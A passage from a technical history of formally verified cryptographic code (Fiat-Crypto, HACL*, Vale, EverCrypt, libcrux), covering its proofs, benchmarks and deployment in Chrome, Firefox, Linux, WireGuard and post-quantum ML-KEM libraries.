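The method above works poorly for P-256. The P-256 prime can also be written as s − c, with s = 2^256, but c is then 2^224 − 2^192 − 2^96 + 1. This is nearly as long as the prime, so each use of the reduction rule shortens a number by only about 32 bits. Fiat-Crypto instead uses Peter Montgomery's method, which removes digits from the bottom of a number rather than the top. Fiat-Crypto stores each number in four 64-bit limbs, with no unused bits.

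In decimal, with 47 and the prime 13 again, adding 13 to 47 gives 60, and dropping the zero gives 6. The result is 47 divided by 10 in arithmetic modulo 13, not the remainder of 47, because 6·10 and 47 both leave the remainder 8. The extra division by 10 does no harm if the program stores every number x as 10x mod 13. The product of 10x and 10y is 100xy, which the step turns into 10xy, the stored form of xy.

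For P-256, the digits are 64-bit words and the program performs the step four times. To multiply A by B, it keeps a running total S, which starts at 0, and takes the words of A one at a time, starting with the lowest. For each word a, it adds a·B to S, then adds the multiple q·p of the prime p that makes the lowest word of S zero, and drops that word. The lowest word of p is 2^64 − 1, which acts like −1 modulo 2^64, so q is the lowest word of S just after a·B is added.

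The total must not outgrow its limbs, and this was the hard part of the proof. Suppose S is below p + B before a step. Since a and q are at most r − 1, the new total is at most

(p + B − 1 + (r − 1)·B + (r − 1)·p) / r = p + B − 1/r,

which is again below p + B. The Coq script for this is only 15 lines long, but Erbsen and colleagues write that finding the right bound took a lot of thought. The general algorithm is about twenty lines long and works for any odd prime. For P-256, it expands into more than a hundred lines of C.

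Erbsen and colleagues also estimated roughly how long the work took. They spent many months trying other ways to represent numbers, but once they had the idea of weight–value pairs, they wrote the code and its proofs in one evening. Getting Coq to carry out the partial evaluation took many more months, and the interval analysis took about two months. Montgomery reduction took several days of thought and, after they reorganised the code, another evening to prove. Most of the effort therefore went into tools they could reuse for other primes.

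### How fast the generated code was

Good implementations of X25519 differ so little in speed that the noise of an ordinary computer can hide the differences. Jason Donenfeld, who was choosing code for his VPN, WireGuard, showed the MIT group how to measure them. Donenfeld (2018), in *new 25519 measurements of formally verified implementations*, describes loading the code into the Linux kernel and turning off all interrupts, which freezes the computer until the test ends. The table gives average processor cycles for one X25519 multiplication on an Intel laptop processor. The first row comes from the 2020 paper.

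| Implementation | Cycles |
|---|---|
| Assembly by Oliveira and others | 121,444 |
| amd64-64, assembly | 151,586 |
| Fiat-Crypto, 64-bit, version B | 152,195 |
| sandy2x, assembly | 154,313 |
| HACL*, 64-bit C | 154,982 |
| curve25519-donna, 64-bit C | 168,502 |
| Fiat-Crypto, 64-bit, version A | 174,637 |
| Fiat-Crypto, 32-bit | 310,585 |
| curve25519-donna, 32-bit C | 529,812 |

Version A, the direct output of the method described above, multiplies two limbs and then multiplies the 128-bit product by 19. Version B differs only in multiplying one of the limbs by 19 first. That product still fits in 64 bits, so the processor avoids a slow 128-bit multiplication, which reduces the cycle count by 13%. The developers first added the trick by hand for this one prime, with a proof that it doesn't change the result, and later built it into the general algorithm.

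In 2019 Erbsen and colleagues claimed to generate the fastest known C code. For X25519 this rests on a lead of less than 2% over HACL*, and they themselves warned that a trivial change in the compiler or the processor could reorder the leading entries. The abridged version calls the code "highly competitive". The clearer gain is in the 32-bit code, which needed 41% fewer cycles than curve25519-donna, even though no expert had written it out for that word size. (The test ran it on a 64-bit processor.)

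On P-256, hand-written assembly was faster than the generated code by a much larger margin. The measurements below are the cycles taken to add two points on the curve, with three compilers. Versions A and B of the generated code compute the same result but express the multiplication of two words differently in C.

| Implementation | Clang | GCC | Intel's compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat-Crypto, version A | 1,811 | 1,828 | 1,143 |
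| Fiat-Crypto, version B | 1,343 | 2,784 | 1,521 |
| OpenSSL, 64-bit C | 1,151 | 2,079 | 1,404 |

OpenSSL's P-256 assembly, nistz256, took about 650 cycles, or about 550 with newer add-with-carry instructions, which made it about twice as fast as the best generated code. Whether the generated code beat OpenSSL's C code depended on the compiler. Version A needed 12% fewer cycles with GCC and 19% fewer with Intel's compiler, but with Clang even the better generated version needed 17% more. With the best compiler for each, the two were almost equal, at 1,143 and 1,151 cycles. Compilers handle long chains of carries poorly, and Erbsen and colleagues found many needless instructions that moved carry bits back and forth.

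The P-256 figures and the X25519 ranking provide little evidence about the project's main claim, that one general algorithm could serve many primes. To test this claim, the researchers searched the archive of an elliptic-curve mailing list and collected all 80 primes its members had mentioned. A Python script of fewer than 300 lines chose the limbs and the order of carries for each prime, and Fiat-Crypto generated code for 64-bit and 32-bit processors. The researchers compared this code with GMP, a widely used library for large integers.

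The generated code was between 1.25 and 10 times as fast as GMP's fastest functions, which gain speed in a way that leaks secrets through their timing. On the 64-bit machine, a thousand runs of a curve computation modulo 2^255 − 19 took 0.06 seconds with the generated code and 0.35 seconds with GMP. For the P-256 prime, the times were 0.11 and 0.33 seconds. GMP is easy to beat because its functions have to work for every number, but for most of these primes nobody had written anything faster.

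The test also showed the limits of running a compiler inside a proof assistant. Generating one program took from tens of seconds to a whole night. For primes longer than 384 bits, Coq ran out of time or memory on all the 64-bit Montgomery versions. Two of the 80 primes got no 64-bit code.

### Chrome 64 and Chrome 65

Erbsen contributed some of BoringSSL's changes in this period from a Google email address. Google also gave the MIT project a research award, and Sloan later joined the company. Fiat-Crypto therefore had better access to a browser's cryptographic library than most academic projects have.

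The first change replaced the 32-bit C code for Curve25519, which BoringSSL kept for processors without suitable assembly. The new code was no faster. According to BoringSSL's *curve25519*, the developer's description of the change, the old code did about 3,550 multiplications of an arbitrary point per second, while the new code did about 3,540 in two runs and 3,015 in a third. The benefit was the proof, and Erbsen and colleagues report that the maintainers "appreciate the reduced need to worry about bugs".

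P-256 followed in December 2017. Erbsen (2017), in *ec/p256.c*, reported a slowdown of about 2% on a 64-bit server, which was less than the variation between runs. On a 32-bit phone, key exchanges fell by 40%, from 241 to 146 per second. He attributed this drop to a change outside the generated code, which stopped the program from leaking information about the secret through its running time. Checking signatures involves no secrets, so BoringSSL kept the old code for it and avoided a 60% slowdown.

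In January 2018, David Benjamin, one of BoringSSL's main developers, generated new Curve25519 code for 64-bit processors without consulting the MIT group. In *Use 51-bit limbs from fiat-crypto in 64-bit*, Benjamin (2018) called Fiat-Crypto "awesome" and described the job as generating the code and fitting it in. With Clang, Ed25519 signatures per second rose from 24,881 to 45,353, because the old C code had been using only 32-bit limbs on 64-bit machines. This is good evidence for the generator approach, since a maintainer with no part in the proofs could produce verified code for a new case.

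At that point, ordinary 64-bit builds still used assembly for X25519 itself, namely amd64-64, whose central step Chen and colleagues had verified in 2014. BoringSSL's *Remove x86_64 x25519 assembly* explains why the maintainers dropped it, although it was about 9% faster than the generated C code at multiplying an arbitrary point. A key exchange needs two multiplications, aG and a(bG), and the first can use a table of precomputed multiples of G. BoringSSL already had such a table for Ed25519, but only the C code could use it.

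| | Assembly | Generated C with table |
|---|---|---|
| aG | 66 µs | 26 µs |
| a(bG) | 66 µs | 72 µs |
| Both | 132 µs | 98 µs |

The whole key exchange took 26% less time. Erbsen and colleagues write that the new code was "more than twice as fast", which is true only of aG. The maintainers could have adapted the assembly to use the table too, but they had never considered it worth the effort of making and reviewing the changes.

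Chrome first included generated code for Curve25519 in version 64 and for P-256 in version 65. The 64-bit Curve25519 code entered BoringSSL only on 23 January 2018, the month Chrome 64 came out, so Chrome 64 probably still used the old assembly for X25519 on most desktop computers.

In 2019 Erbsen and colleagues wrote that "about half" of the HTTPS connections opened by browsers worldwide used their code. They multiplied two figures. Chrome from version 65 onwards had about 60% of the browser market, and 90% of connections used X25519 or P-256, so

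0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54.

The 90% came from Benjamin, who had counted connections made by Chrome in 2017. The calculation assumes that Chrome's share of connections equals its market share, and that the 90% still held two years later. A modest error in either assumption could move the result by several percentage points, but "about half" is a fair description. The phrase refers to connections in which the browser used generated field arithmetic at some point during the key exchange, and the proofs covered only that arithmetic.

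### What the proof leaves to trust

For a generated multiplication, the theorem has roughly this form: if all the input limbs are within the stated ranges, the output limbs are within theirs, and

eval(output) mod p = eval(s) · eval(t) mod p,

where eval adds up the limbs times their weights. A reader has to trust this statement, Coq's proof checker, the program that prints the C code, and the C compiler. The list is shorter than that for HACL*, because Fiat-Crypto uses no SMT solver and a small core program inside Coq checks every step.

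The compiler was a weakness. When the MIT group first ran their P-256 code, it gave wrong answers because GCC 7.1.1 had miscompiled it. Clang 4.0 crashed on the same code. Newer versions of both compilers handled it correctly. The first test exposed the GCC error, but tests could have missed a rarer one, and the proof about the C code would not have caught it. The proof also does not rule out timing leaks that a compiler introduces. Erbsen and colleagues presumed that GCC and Clang would not introduce any, apart from occasional bugs.

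The theorem applies only to inputs within certain ranges, so the calling code must keep its inputs within them. An addition without a carry produces larger limbs than a multiplication does, and several additions before a multiplication may exceed the permitted range. BoringSSL's developers defined two C types for field elements, one for small limbs and one for larger limbs, so that the compiler rejects some of these mistakes. Their wrappers around the generated functions also check the ranges with assertions, but there is no proof that the rest of the code always satisfies them.

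Much of that remaining code was hand-written. The generated Curve25519 functions add, subtract, multiply and square field elements and convert them to and from bytes. As late as 2020, BoringSSL's developers still maintained by hand the branch-free swap, the division of field elements, the formulas for adding points, and the loop over the bits of the secret. A mistake in any of these would give a wrong point even if every field operation were correct. Benjamin noted in his change that the functions he had written by hand "warrant more review", although they only redistributed bits between limbs. For P-256, Erbsen converted the table of precomputed points into Montgomery form with a short Python script that checked its own arithmetic.

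The MIT group had also written and proved versions of some of these parts, but their timing proofs covered only the straight-line arithmetic. BoringSSL later adopted more verified code. According to its current description, the functions for doubling and adding points on P-256 also come from Fiat-Crypto, where the developers wrote them in Bedrock2, a small language designed for proofs, and translated them to C.

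The maintainers have also started using assembly for X25519 again, now derived from Fiat-Crypto's algorithms. BoringSSL's *Add saturated X25519 for x86_64+ADX running Linux* reports a 31.2% gain for multiplying an arbitrary point on newer processors. The translated Bedrock2 code still relies on a hand-written C file, bedrock_unverified_platform, for basic operations.

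## Verified assembly, the Linux kernel and faster Firefox code, 2018–2020

Firefox and Chrome had each started with verified code from a single research group. Jason Donenfeld used code from both groups for his VPN, WireGuard, which encrypts traffic inside the Linux kernel. On 18 January 2018, he announced that WireGuard now computed X25519 with HACL* on 64-bit processors and with Fiat-Crypto on 32-bit ones (Donenfeld, 2018, *Formally Verified Cryptographic Primitive Implementations*).

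Donenfeld wanted proofs to rule out hidden arithmetic bugs, but the verified code was also faster. On one laptop processor, HACL* took 109,783 cycles for a multiplication, 10% fewer than the 64-bit version of curve25519-donna that it replaced. Fiat-Crypto took 232,710 cycles, 43% fewer than the 32-bit version, and used much less stack memory, which is scarce in a kernel. WireGuard's other primitives remained unverified, and Donenfeld planned to replace them gradually.

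### From Zinc to lib/crypto

At the time, WireGuard was a separate module that Linux users had to install themselves. To bring it into the kernel, Donenfeld proposed a new cryptographic library, Zinc. In August, Donenfeld (2018, *zinc*) submitted both X25519 implementations for the library, with 607 lines of self-tests.

The kernel never gained a library called Zinc. In October 2019 another kernel developer, Ard Biesheuvel, submitted the same code for lib/crypto, which already held other cryptographic routines. Biesheuvel and Donenfeld (2019), in *crypto*, dropped Zinc's special handling of vector instructions and simplified its support for processor-specific versions. Donenfeld's change is part of Linux 5.5, released in January 2020. WireGuard followed in Linux 5.6 in March 2020, about two months after the verified code it needed.

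Many PCs did not run this C code. The kernel's X25519 function calls a processor-specific version if there is one, and the C code otherwise. On recent Intel processors, WireGuard's own module used unverified assembly by Oliveira and others until January 2020.

### What hand edits do to a proof

Donenfeld wrote that the C code had been changed "to be friendly to kernel space and to be generally less horrendous looking", with an effort to keep it verified. The original proof covers only the original program, so after an edit someone has to show that the new program does the same thing.

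A reader can check a renamed variable at a glance, but other edits need more thought. The 2018 version of the 32-bit code read its input four bytes at a time, using a function that expects each address to be a multiple of four. The 2019 version uses a function that works for any address, because some processors cannot directly read a word from an address that isn't a multiple of four. This edit was probably an improvement. But Fiat-Crypto's theorem about field arithmetic treats the inputs as numbers, so a kernel developer cannot use it to check whether either version reads memory safely.

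An edit can also remove a safeguard without changing any computation. The 32-bit file has the same two types for field elements as BoringSSL. In `fe`, the larger limbs stay below 1.125·2^26, and in `fe_loose` they may reach 3.375·2^26. Addition takes two `fe` values and returns an `fe_loose`, which multiplication accepts but another addition does not. If a developer merged the two types to tidy up the file, the program would give the same results, but the compiler would no longer reject later code that adds too many numbers in a row and exceeds the range the proof assumes.

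The kernel's C files no longer matched the generators' output, so they would have failed Mozilla's automatic comparison. The code still deserved more trust than ordinary C, because the edits were mostly superficial and the self-tests would catch gross mistakes. But the commit message described the code as "formally verified", which was slightly more than anyone had proved.

### How Vale verifies assembly

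The fastest cryptographic code was still usually assembly. OpenSSL generates much of its assembly with hard-to-read Perl scripts. *Vale* (Bond, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2017) reports that developers found three separate bugs in OpenSSL's Poly1305 assembly alone in less than a month in 2016. The team built the Vale language for Project Everest so that programmers could write assembly together with its proof.

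A programmer first describes the processor as a mathematical model. Each state consists of the contents of the registers and memory, and a flag named ok, which becomes false if the program crashes. The model defines how each instruction changes the state. To prove that code is safe, the programmer shows that ok is still true in every state the code can reach from a permitted starting state.

Bond and colleagues illustrate the method with a procedure that adds 3 to the 32-bit register r7. In slightly simplified notation, it reads:

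```
procedure Add3ToR7()
    modifies r7
    requires r7 < 2^32 - 3
    ensures  r7 == old(r7) + 3
{ AddOne(r7); AddOne(r7); AddOne(r7); }
```

`AddOne` has its own contract, which requires its register to be below 2^32 − 1, so that adding 1 cannot overflow, and ensures that the register grows by exactly 1. r7 is below 2^32 − 3 before the first call, below 2^32 − 2 before the second, and below 2^32 − 1 before the third, so all three calls are allowed. With a fourth call, the proof would fail, because r7 could by then be as large as 2^32 − 1.

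The underlying add instruction can have several contracts. In one, the result is the sum modulo 2^32. Another requires that the sum fit in the register and guarantees that the result is the ordinary sum, which simplifies later proofs. The programmer has to prove both from the processor model and can then use whichever is convenient.

Vale takes such a source file and produces a data structure representing the code, along with a proof about that structure. In the 2017 version, Dafny, a verification system that relies on the solver Z3, checked the proof. An error in Vale itself would therefore cause the proof to be rejected rather than produce faulty code. Users still have to trust the specification, the processor model, Dafny, and the programs that print and assemble the code, but they don't have to trust a compiler.

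A second program checks for leaks by tracking which values in the code may depend on secrets. If r1 holds part of a key and the code computes r2 = r1 + 1, then r2 counts as secret. If the code then sets r2 to 0, r2 becomes public again. The checker rejects any program in which a branch or memory address depends on a secret. Bond and colleagues proved that every program it accepts has secret independence, so the proof doesn't have to be repeated for each program. The checker may also reject harmless programs, which the programmer then has to rewrite.

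Some of Vale's early programs were as fast as OpenSSL's, but its first AES-GCM code encrypted 990 megabytes per second, compared with up to 6,400 for OpenSSL's assembly.

### One specification for C and assembly

The C code in HACL* was portable but slower than the best assembly, while the assembly in Vale ran only on certain processors. *EverCrypt*, by Protzenko, Parno and colleagues, combined and largely rewrote the two collections as a single library that selects the right version for each computer.

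X25519, for example, has two versions of its field arithmetic. The C version stores each field element in five limbs of 51 bits, and the assembly version stores it in four limbs of 64 bits. F* checks both against the same specification. The rest of X25519, including the ladder and the conversion to and from bytes, is shared C code that can call either version. The proof of the shared code relies only on the specification, so it holds for both.

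The difficult part was the call from C into assembly. In Low*, the source language of HACL*, memory consists of separate arrays. In Vale, it is one long sequence of bytes, and a procedure finds its arguments in registers. Fromherz, Giannarakis and colleagues (2018), in *A Verified, Efficient Embedding of a Verifiable Assembly Language*, had embedded a subset of 64-bit Intel assembly in F*, so that one system could check both sides. But an additional tool had to print the connecting code, which the user then edited and completed. EverCrypt replaces this tool with a mathematical definition of a call:

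1. Lay out the C arrays as bytes and place the arguments where the operating system's rules require. On Linux, the first goes into the register rdi and the second into rsi.
2. Run the assembly in Vale's model of the processor.
3. Turn the bytes back into arrays and return the value in the register rax.

F* uses this definition to prove once, for any number of arguments, that an assembly procedure's contract also holds when C code calls the procedure. The definition is part of the trusted computing base. It is 17 lines long but relies on about 1,600 lines of other definitions. Because HACL* enforces secret independence through types and Vale enforces it through its leak checker, the combined guarantee depends on a theorem by Fromherz and colleagues that F* does not check.

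Choosing between versions can also cause errors. A program that uses an instruction the processor lacks will crash, and unverified libraries have crashed whole kernels this way, partly because Intel and AMD report their processors' features inconsistently. In EverCrypt, the assembly for X25519 has the precondition that the processor supports two sets of instructions, ADX and BMI2. F* rejects C code that calls the assembly without first establishing this. The C code does so by calling another verified routine that reads the processor's features, and it stores the result because reading them is slow. ARM processors lack the instruction for reading these features, so a few hand-written lines, which no proof covers, determine whether the C compiler includes the check.

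EverCrypt consists of about 124,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs, including tests and two applications. This source generates about 29,000 lines of C and 14,700 lines of assembly, so each generated line required nearly three lines of source. People have to trust about 8,600 lines of specification, more than half of which describe the processor and the calls between languages, while the rest describe cryptography. The library took three person-years, plus about one more for tools and testing. Checking all of it takes 5 hours 45 minutes, or less than 18 minutes if a powerful desktop computer checks many parts at once.

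Protzenko and colleagues also reviewed the 24 OpenSSL vulnerabilities mentioned earlier. They concluded that their guarantees would have prevented all but one, in which OpenSSL loaded prime numbers from a file without checking that they were safe to use. This is their own assessment, and it includes vulnerabilities in algorithms that EverCrypt did not yet offer.

### As fast as the best unverified code

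With four full 64-bit limbs, a multiplication needs 16 products of limbs instead of 25, but every addition may produce a carry. Ordinary instructions keep the carry in a single flag, so a program that alternates between two long additions overwrites one carry with the other. ADX provides a second flag. In 2017 Oliveira and others used it to make X25519 at least 20% faster than earlier implementations.

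A year later, Donenfeld and others compared this assembly with HACL* and Fiat-Crypto and found several serious errors in its arithmetic. Fixing them made the code slightly slower. Verified code thus served as a reference for testing unverified code while it was still too slow to replace it. EverCrypt's assembly uses the same approach as Oliveira's, but is verified. The table shows how many cycles each implementation needed for one X25519 multiplication on an Intel processor.

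| Implementation | Language | Verified | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| curve25519-donna | C | no | 159,634 |
| Fiat-Crypto | C | field arithmetic | 145,248 |
| EverCrypt, portable | C | yes | 135,636 |
| OpenSSL | assembly with ADX | no | 118,604 |
| Oliveira and others | assembly with ADX | no | 115,122 |
| EverCrypt, for ADX | C and assembly | yes | 113,614 |

Protzenko and colleagues called EverCrypt's implementation the fastest on record, verified or not. It was only about 1% faster than Oliveira's code, which might be faster on other processors. Its lead over Fiat-Crypto was clearer, with 22% fewer cycles.

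AES-GCM matters more for browsers because it encrypts most web traffic. In 2013 an OpenSSL developer submitted a faster version that passed the standard tests but would have let an attacker forge arbitrary messages. Someone noticed the flaw before the official release. OpenSSL's fast code is hard to check because it mixes the instructions for encryption with those for authentication and processes six 128-bit blocks at once. Its main loop has more than 250 instructions.

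The EverCrypt team translated this code into Vale. They first verified one version that only encrypts and another that only authenticates, then merged the two programs and their proofs by hand. The merged program was at least as fast as OpenSSL's, taking less than one cycle per byte for long messages, and more than six times as fast as Vale's earlier version. It ran only on 64-bit Intel-compatible processors that supported the instructions it needed, and EverCrypt had no portable C version of AES-GCM for other processors.

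### New assembly for WireGuard

On 21 January 2020, Donenfeld replaced Oliveira's assembly in WireGuard's module for older kernels with the code from HACL* and Vale. The module's change log, WireGuard (2021), includes his measurements on ten Intel processors. The verified code was faster on four, by up to 1.6%, and slower on six, by up to 1.3%. Donenfeld called such speed "quite remarkable" for verified code. Microsoft's web page for *Vale* lists Linux and Firefox among the projects that have integrated code from EverCrypt.

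The proofs do not cover multiplication of the fixed base point, which WireGuard uses to create its own public keys. Donenfeld kept a faster method for this operation and built it on the verified field arithmetic. He dropped a version for Intel's Haswell processors, which lack ADX, because it would have doubled the code for one old generation of chips.

The assembly sits inside C functions, with a list that tells the compiler which registers the assembly uses. In kernels with certain security options, the compiler had only two registers left for three variables and could not build the code. In 2021 Mathias Krause fixed the list by hand. Donenfeld then updated the file to match the latest output of Vale and EverCrypt, so this time the hand edit did not leave the file permanently different from the generated code.

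EverCrypt and WireGuard still depend on a C compiler for everything outside the assembly. *Jasmin* (Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues, 2017) introduced a language of the same name that removes this dependence. It has loops, functions and named variables like C, but the programmer also controls individual instructions. Its compiler translates programs to assembly, and a Coq proof shows that the translation preserves their results. In *The Last Mile*, Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues (2019) proved ChaCha20 and Poly1305 correct by game hopping, a method cryptographers use for security proofs. They began with a simple program that matches the specification, optimised it step by step, and used EasyCrypt to prove that each version computes the same result as the one before. They reported that their code outperformed the fastest unverified implementations. Protzenko and colleagues, whose EverCrypt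 library competes with Jasmin's, found the Jasmin code about four times slower than OpenSSL's best code for ChaCha20-Poly1305. The two claims are partly compatible, because OpenSSL optimises the two primitives jointly, while the Jasmin team had optimised each separately and the EverCrypt team had to combine them for the test. The Jasmin work covered only a few primitives on Intel-compatible processors.

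### Firefox 69, 77 and 79

Mozilla's next updates used work from both HACL* and Fiat-Crypto. Mozilla's *Performance Improvements via Formally-Verified Cryptography in Firefox* (2020) describes three changes:

- On 32-bit processors, X25519 now used field arithmetic from Fiat-Crypto and became nearly ten times as fast. This was presumably the change in Firefox 69, since Mozilla assigns the others to later versions.
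- On 64-bit processors, newer HACL* code made X25519 about 27% faster in Firefox 77. Windows users received it with Firefox 79.
- The throughput of ChaCha20-Poly1305 doubled in Firefox 77 on processors with AVX2, a set of instructions for 256-bit vectors.

The tenfold gain was due more to the slowness of Mozilla's old code than to the speed of Fiat-Crypto, which was only about 1.7 times as fast as the 32-bit version of curve25519-donna in Donenfeld's tests.

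Vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at a time. ChaCha20 suits them well because its blocks do not depend on each other. Poly1305 is harder. It takes the blocks b₁, b₂, … of a message in turn, adds each to a running total, and multiplies the total by a secret number r modulo 2^130 − 5. Each step needs the result of the step before. For four blocks, the calculation is

(((b₁·r + b₂)·r + b₃)·r + b₄)·r = b₁·r⁴ + b₂·r³ + b₃·r² + b₄·r.

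The right-hand side has four separate products, so a program can compute the powers of r in advance and then calculate all four at once. For a longer message, it keeps four running totals, multiplies each by r⁴ between groups of four blocks, and combines them at the end. A proof of the vectorised code must establish everything a proof of the simple version does, and also that this rearrangement always gives the same tag as the specification.

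The HACL* team developed libraries that let the simple and vectorised versions share much of their code and proofs. On processors without AVX2, Firefox uses a version for 128-bit vectors or one without vectors.

Mozilla planned to add verified P-256 code in Firefox 81, and named AES-GCM and the larger curves P-384 and P-521 as later goals. The table summarises the position at the end of 2020. For Firefox, it relies on Mozilla's July announcement and so lists P-256 as a planned addition.

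| Code | Firefox | Chrome | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| X25519: field arithmetic | verified | verified | verified, with some hand edits |
| X25519: ladder and the rest of the multiplication | verified on 64-bit processors only | unverified | verified on 64-bit processors only, except for WireGuard's fast base-point method |
| P-256: field arithmetic | verified code planned | verified | unverified |
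| ChaCha20 and Poly1305 | verified | unverified | unverified |
| AES-GCM | unverified | unverified | unverified |
| Protocol code (TLS or WireGuard) | unverified | unverified | unverified |

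## Post-quantum code and proofs written by AI, 2021–2026

A large quantum computer would break X25519 and P-256, and an attacker can record encrypted traffic today in the hope of decrypting it later. Browser makers therefore added a new key exchange, ML-KEM, in 2024, the year NIST standardised it. ML-KEM is meant to withstand quantum computers because recovering its secret amounts to solving a large system of linear equations with small random errors. The browser sends a public key, and the server uses it to encrypt a random secret and sends the result back. Most of the arithmetic is on polynomials with 256 coefficients, each a number modulo 3329.

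Firefox and Chrome run ML-KEM together with X25519 and derive the session keys from both results, so an attacker has to break both.

### Who ships verified ML-KEM

Mozilla's *NSS 3.105 release notes* list ML-KEM code from the Rust library libcrux and support for ML-KEM in TLS. Beurdouche (2024) announced that version in *NSS 3.105 Release* on 26 September 2024, and the Mozilla developer jschanck then switched Firefox 132 to the combined key exchange. Libcrux comes from Cryspen, where Karthikeyan Bhargavan of the HACL* team now works. In 2026 Mozilla also added libcrux's version of ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme, to NSS 3.128.

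Cryspen's *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography* claims functional correctness, secret independence and freedom from panics (run-time errors that stop a Rust program). The description of Cryspen's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024) lists the library's portable and AVX2 code as verified, but not its version for Arm processors.

Chrome has offered the same key exchange since version 131, according to Cryspen's *X25519MLKEM768 TLS-Handshake in Bertie*. *Implement X25519MLKEM768 for TLS*, the change that added it to Chrome's library, BoringSSL, mentions no proof. Google had partnered with Cryspen, but *Using Formally Verified Post-Quantum Algorithms at Scale* (Bhargavan, Erbsen and colleagues, March 2025) still listed integration into BoringSSL as a next step. At that point, Chrome had verified field arithmetic for X25519 but not for ML-KEM.

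Amazon used two tools to verify the ML-KEM code in AWS-LC, the library behind many of its cloud services. This code, mlkem-native, is written in C, with assembly for the innermost computations. Amazon Web Services (2026) counts 191 proofs for the C code with CBMC, which follows C code through a bounded number of loop iterations and uses a solver to search for an input that causes an error. These proofs cover memory safety and type safety, but not whether the C code computes the right result. Another 36 proofs, in the proof assistant HOL Light, show that the assembly is correct, memory-safe and secret-independent. Kostic, Becker and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*, report that the new code is 2.08 to 2.78 times as fast on Amazon's Graviton processors.

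According to *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026), Apple proved that its portable C versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA match formal versions of the standards, and that its Arm subroutines are equivalent to the C code they replace. Apple's tool could not handle ML-DSA messages of arbitrary length, so Apple tested those instead.

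The table lists the ML-KEM code that these and other projects use. A dash means that the descriptions cited here mention no proof.

| Software | ML-KEM code | Tools | Covered by proofs | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | libcrux, translated to C | hax, F* | correctness, no panics, secret independence | NSS since September 2024 |
| Chrome | BoringSSL | – | – | since Chrome 131 |
| Signal, OpenSSH | libcrux | hax, F* | as for Firefox | by March 2025 |
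| AWS-LC | mlkem-native | CBMC, HOL Light | memory safety of the C code; correctness, memory safety and secret independence of the assembly | by May 2026 |
| Windows test builds | SymCrypt | Aeneas, Lean | correctness, no panics | by July 2026 |
| Go | Go's own package | – | – | on by default since Go 1.24 |

The entry for Go is based on a personal blog. In *Roughly one in twelve*, bshastry describes libcrux as formally verified but does not say the same of Go's package.

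Older verified code has also spread. In *From C to Rust*, Protzenko names Python and Firefox as large projects that adopted verified C code. Bhargavan (2026) confirms in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that HACL* code remains in the Linux kernel. By 2026, HACL* and its Vale assembly had grown to 245,000 lines of verified source, which produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly.

### From generated C to Rust that developers write

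HACL*, Fiat-Crypto and Vale generate the code that users run. Ho and colleagues, who include HACL*'s Jonathan Protzenko, write that engineers distrust generated code because they doubt their teams could own it and develop it further. Newer tools start from Rust code written by a programmer and leave it unchanged.

Rust suits this purpose because its compiler controls which code can change a piece of memory. In C, two pointers may refer to the same array, so the contract of HACL*'s `fsum` must require that its inputs do not overlap. In Rust, while one function has permission to change a value, no other part of the program can read or change it. A verification tool can therefore treat a function that overwrites x as a mathematical function that takes the old x and returns the new one.

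Ho and colleagues illustrate the method with a function, simplified from their ML-KEM code, that reduces a number modulo Q = 3329:

```
fn reduce(x: &mut u64) {
    let quotient = (*x * R) >> 32;
    *x = *x - quotient * Q;
}
```

The constant R is 1,290,168, which is 2^32 divided by Q, rounded up. Multiplying by R and shifting right by 32 bits approximates division by Q without the processor's division instruction. For x = 5000, the first line gives 1.50…, rounded down to 1, and the second gives 5000 − 3329 = 1671.

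Aeneas, a tool from Microsoft and the French institute Inria, translates this function into Lean. The translation takes x and returns either a new number or a failure, because Rust's arithmetic may overflow. The theorem to prove is that if x is below 2Q, the function succeeds and returns x mod Q. The proof must show that neither product exceeds 64 bits, that the subtraction does not go below zero, and that the result equals x mod Q. For a function this small, the Aeneas library finds the whole proof after a two-line instruction.

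Hax, which Cryspen uses for libcrux, works in a similar way but translates Rust into F*. Programmers write contracts as annotations in the Rust source, and Z3 tries to prove that the code meets them. With Aeneas, specifications and proofs stay in separate Lean files, so the programmers do not have to see them.

Bhargavan and colleagues had expected ML-KEM to be easier than elliptic curves in one respect, because a number below 3329 fits into one machine word and the reference code therefore has no limbs or chains of carries. The optimisations make it difficult. Fast code postpones reductions, which lets numbers grow, and computes on many coefficients at once. It also packs coefficients of 12, 11, 10, 5, 4 or 1 bits into bytes and unpacks them. With a portable and an AVX2 version of each routine, libcrux has 24 hand-optimised variants of this packing code. The team wrote one F* proof procedure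 that handles all 24 automatically, but much of the rest still needed manual proofs. The library's 16,000 lines of Rust became a 28,000-line F* model.

Verification also exposed a timing leak. As in HACL*, the team gives secret numbers a type that does not allow division, which revealed that its own Rust code divided a number that depended on the secret. The code written by ML-KEM's designers had the same fault, named KyberSlash. *Verified ML-KEM (Kyber) in Rust* (Bhargavan, Kiefer and Tamvada, 2024) reports that the fault would have allowed an attacker to recover the private key.

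Hax can also handle code that does no cryptography itself, such as the wrappers that earlier projects only tested. In *Real-World Verification of Software for Cryptographic Applications* (2025), Oliveira, Hülsing and colleagues verified part of Sandwich, a Rust library that sets up TLS connections through OpenSSL. One contract lets the code call OpenSSL's function for setting the minimum TLS version only if the user has configured that version. Another requires that, if the setup reports success, OpenSSL has received the user's chosen way of checking certificates. The code has about 1,500 lines, and F* proves the properties in seconds. But the team first had to annotate every function between the user's configuration and the calls to OpenSSL, and the proofs assume that OpenSSL itself is correct.

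Firefox, however, still receives generated C. NSS, BoringSSL and OpenSSH need C code, so Cryspen translates its verified Rust into C with Eurydice. Eurydice builds on KaRaMeL, the program that produces HACL*'s C code, and users have to trust both programs. The move to Rust has therefore changed the work of people who write cryptographic code more than the work of Mozilla's reviewers.

### SymCrypt in Rust

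Microsoft avoids the translation to C for its own products. Windows takes its cryptography from SymCrypt, a library that Microsoft is gradually rewriting in Rust. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, a July 2026 post, states that Windows test builds include Rust code with complete proofs for ML-KEM and SHA-3, the family of hash functions that ML-KEM relies on.

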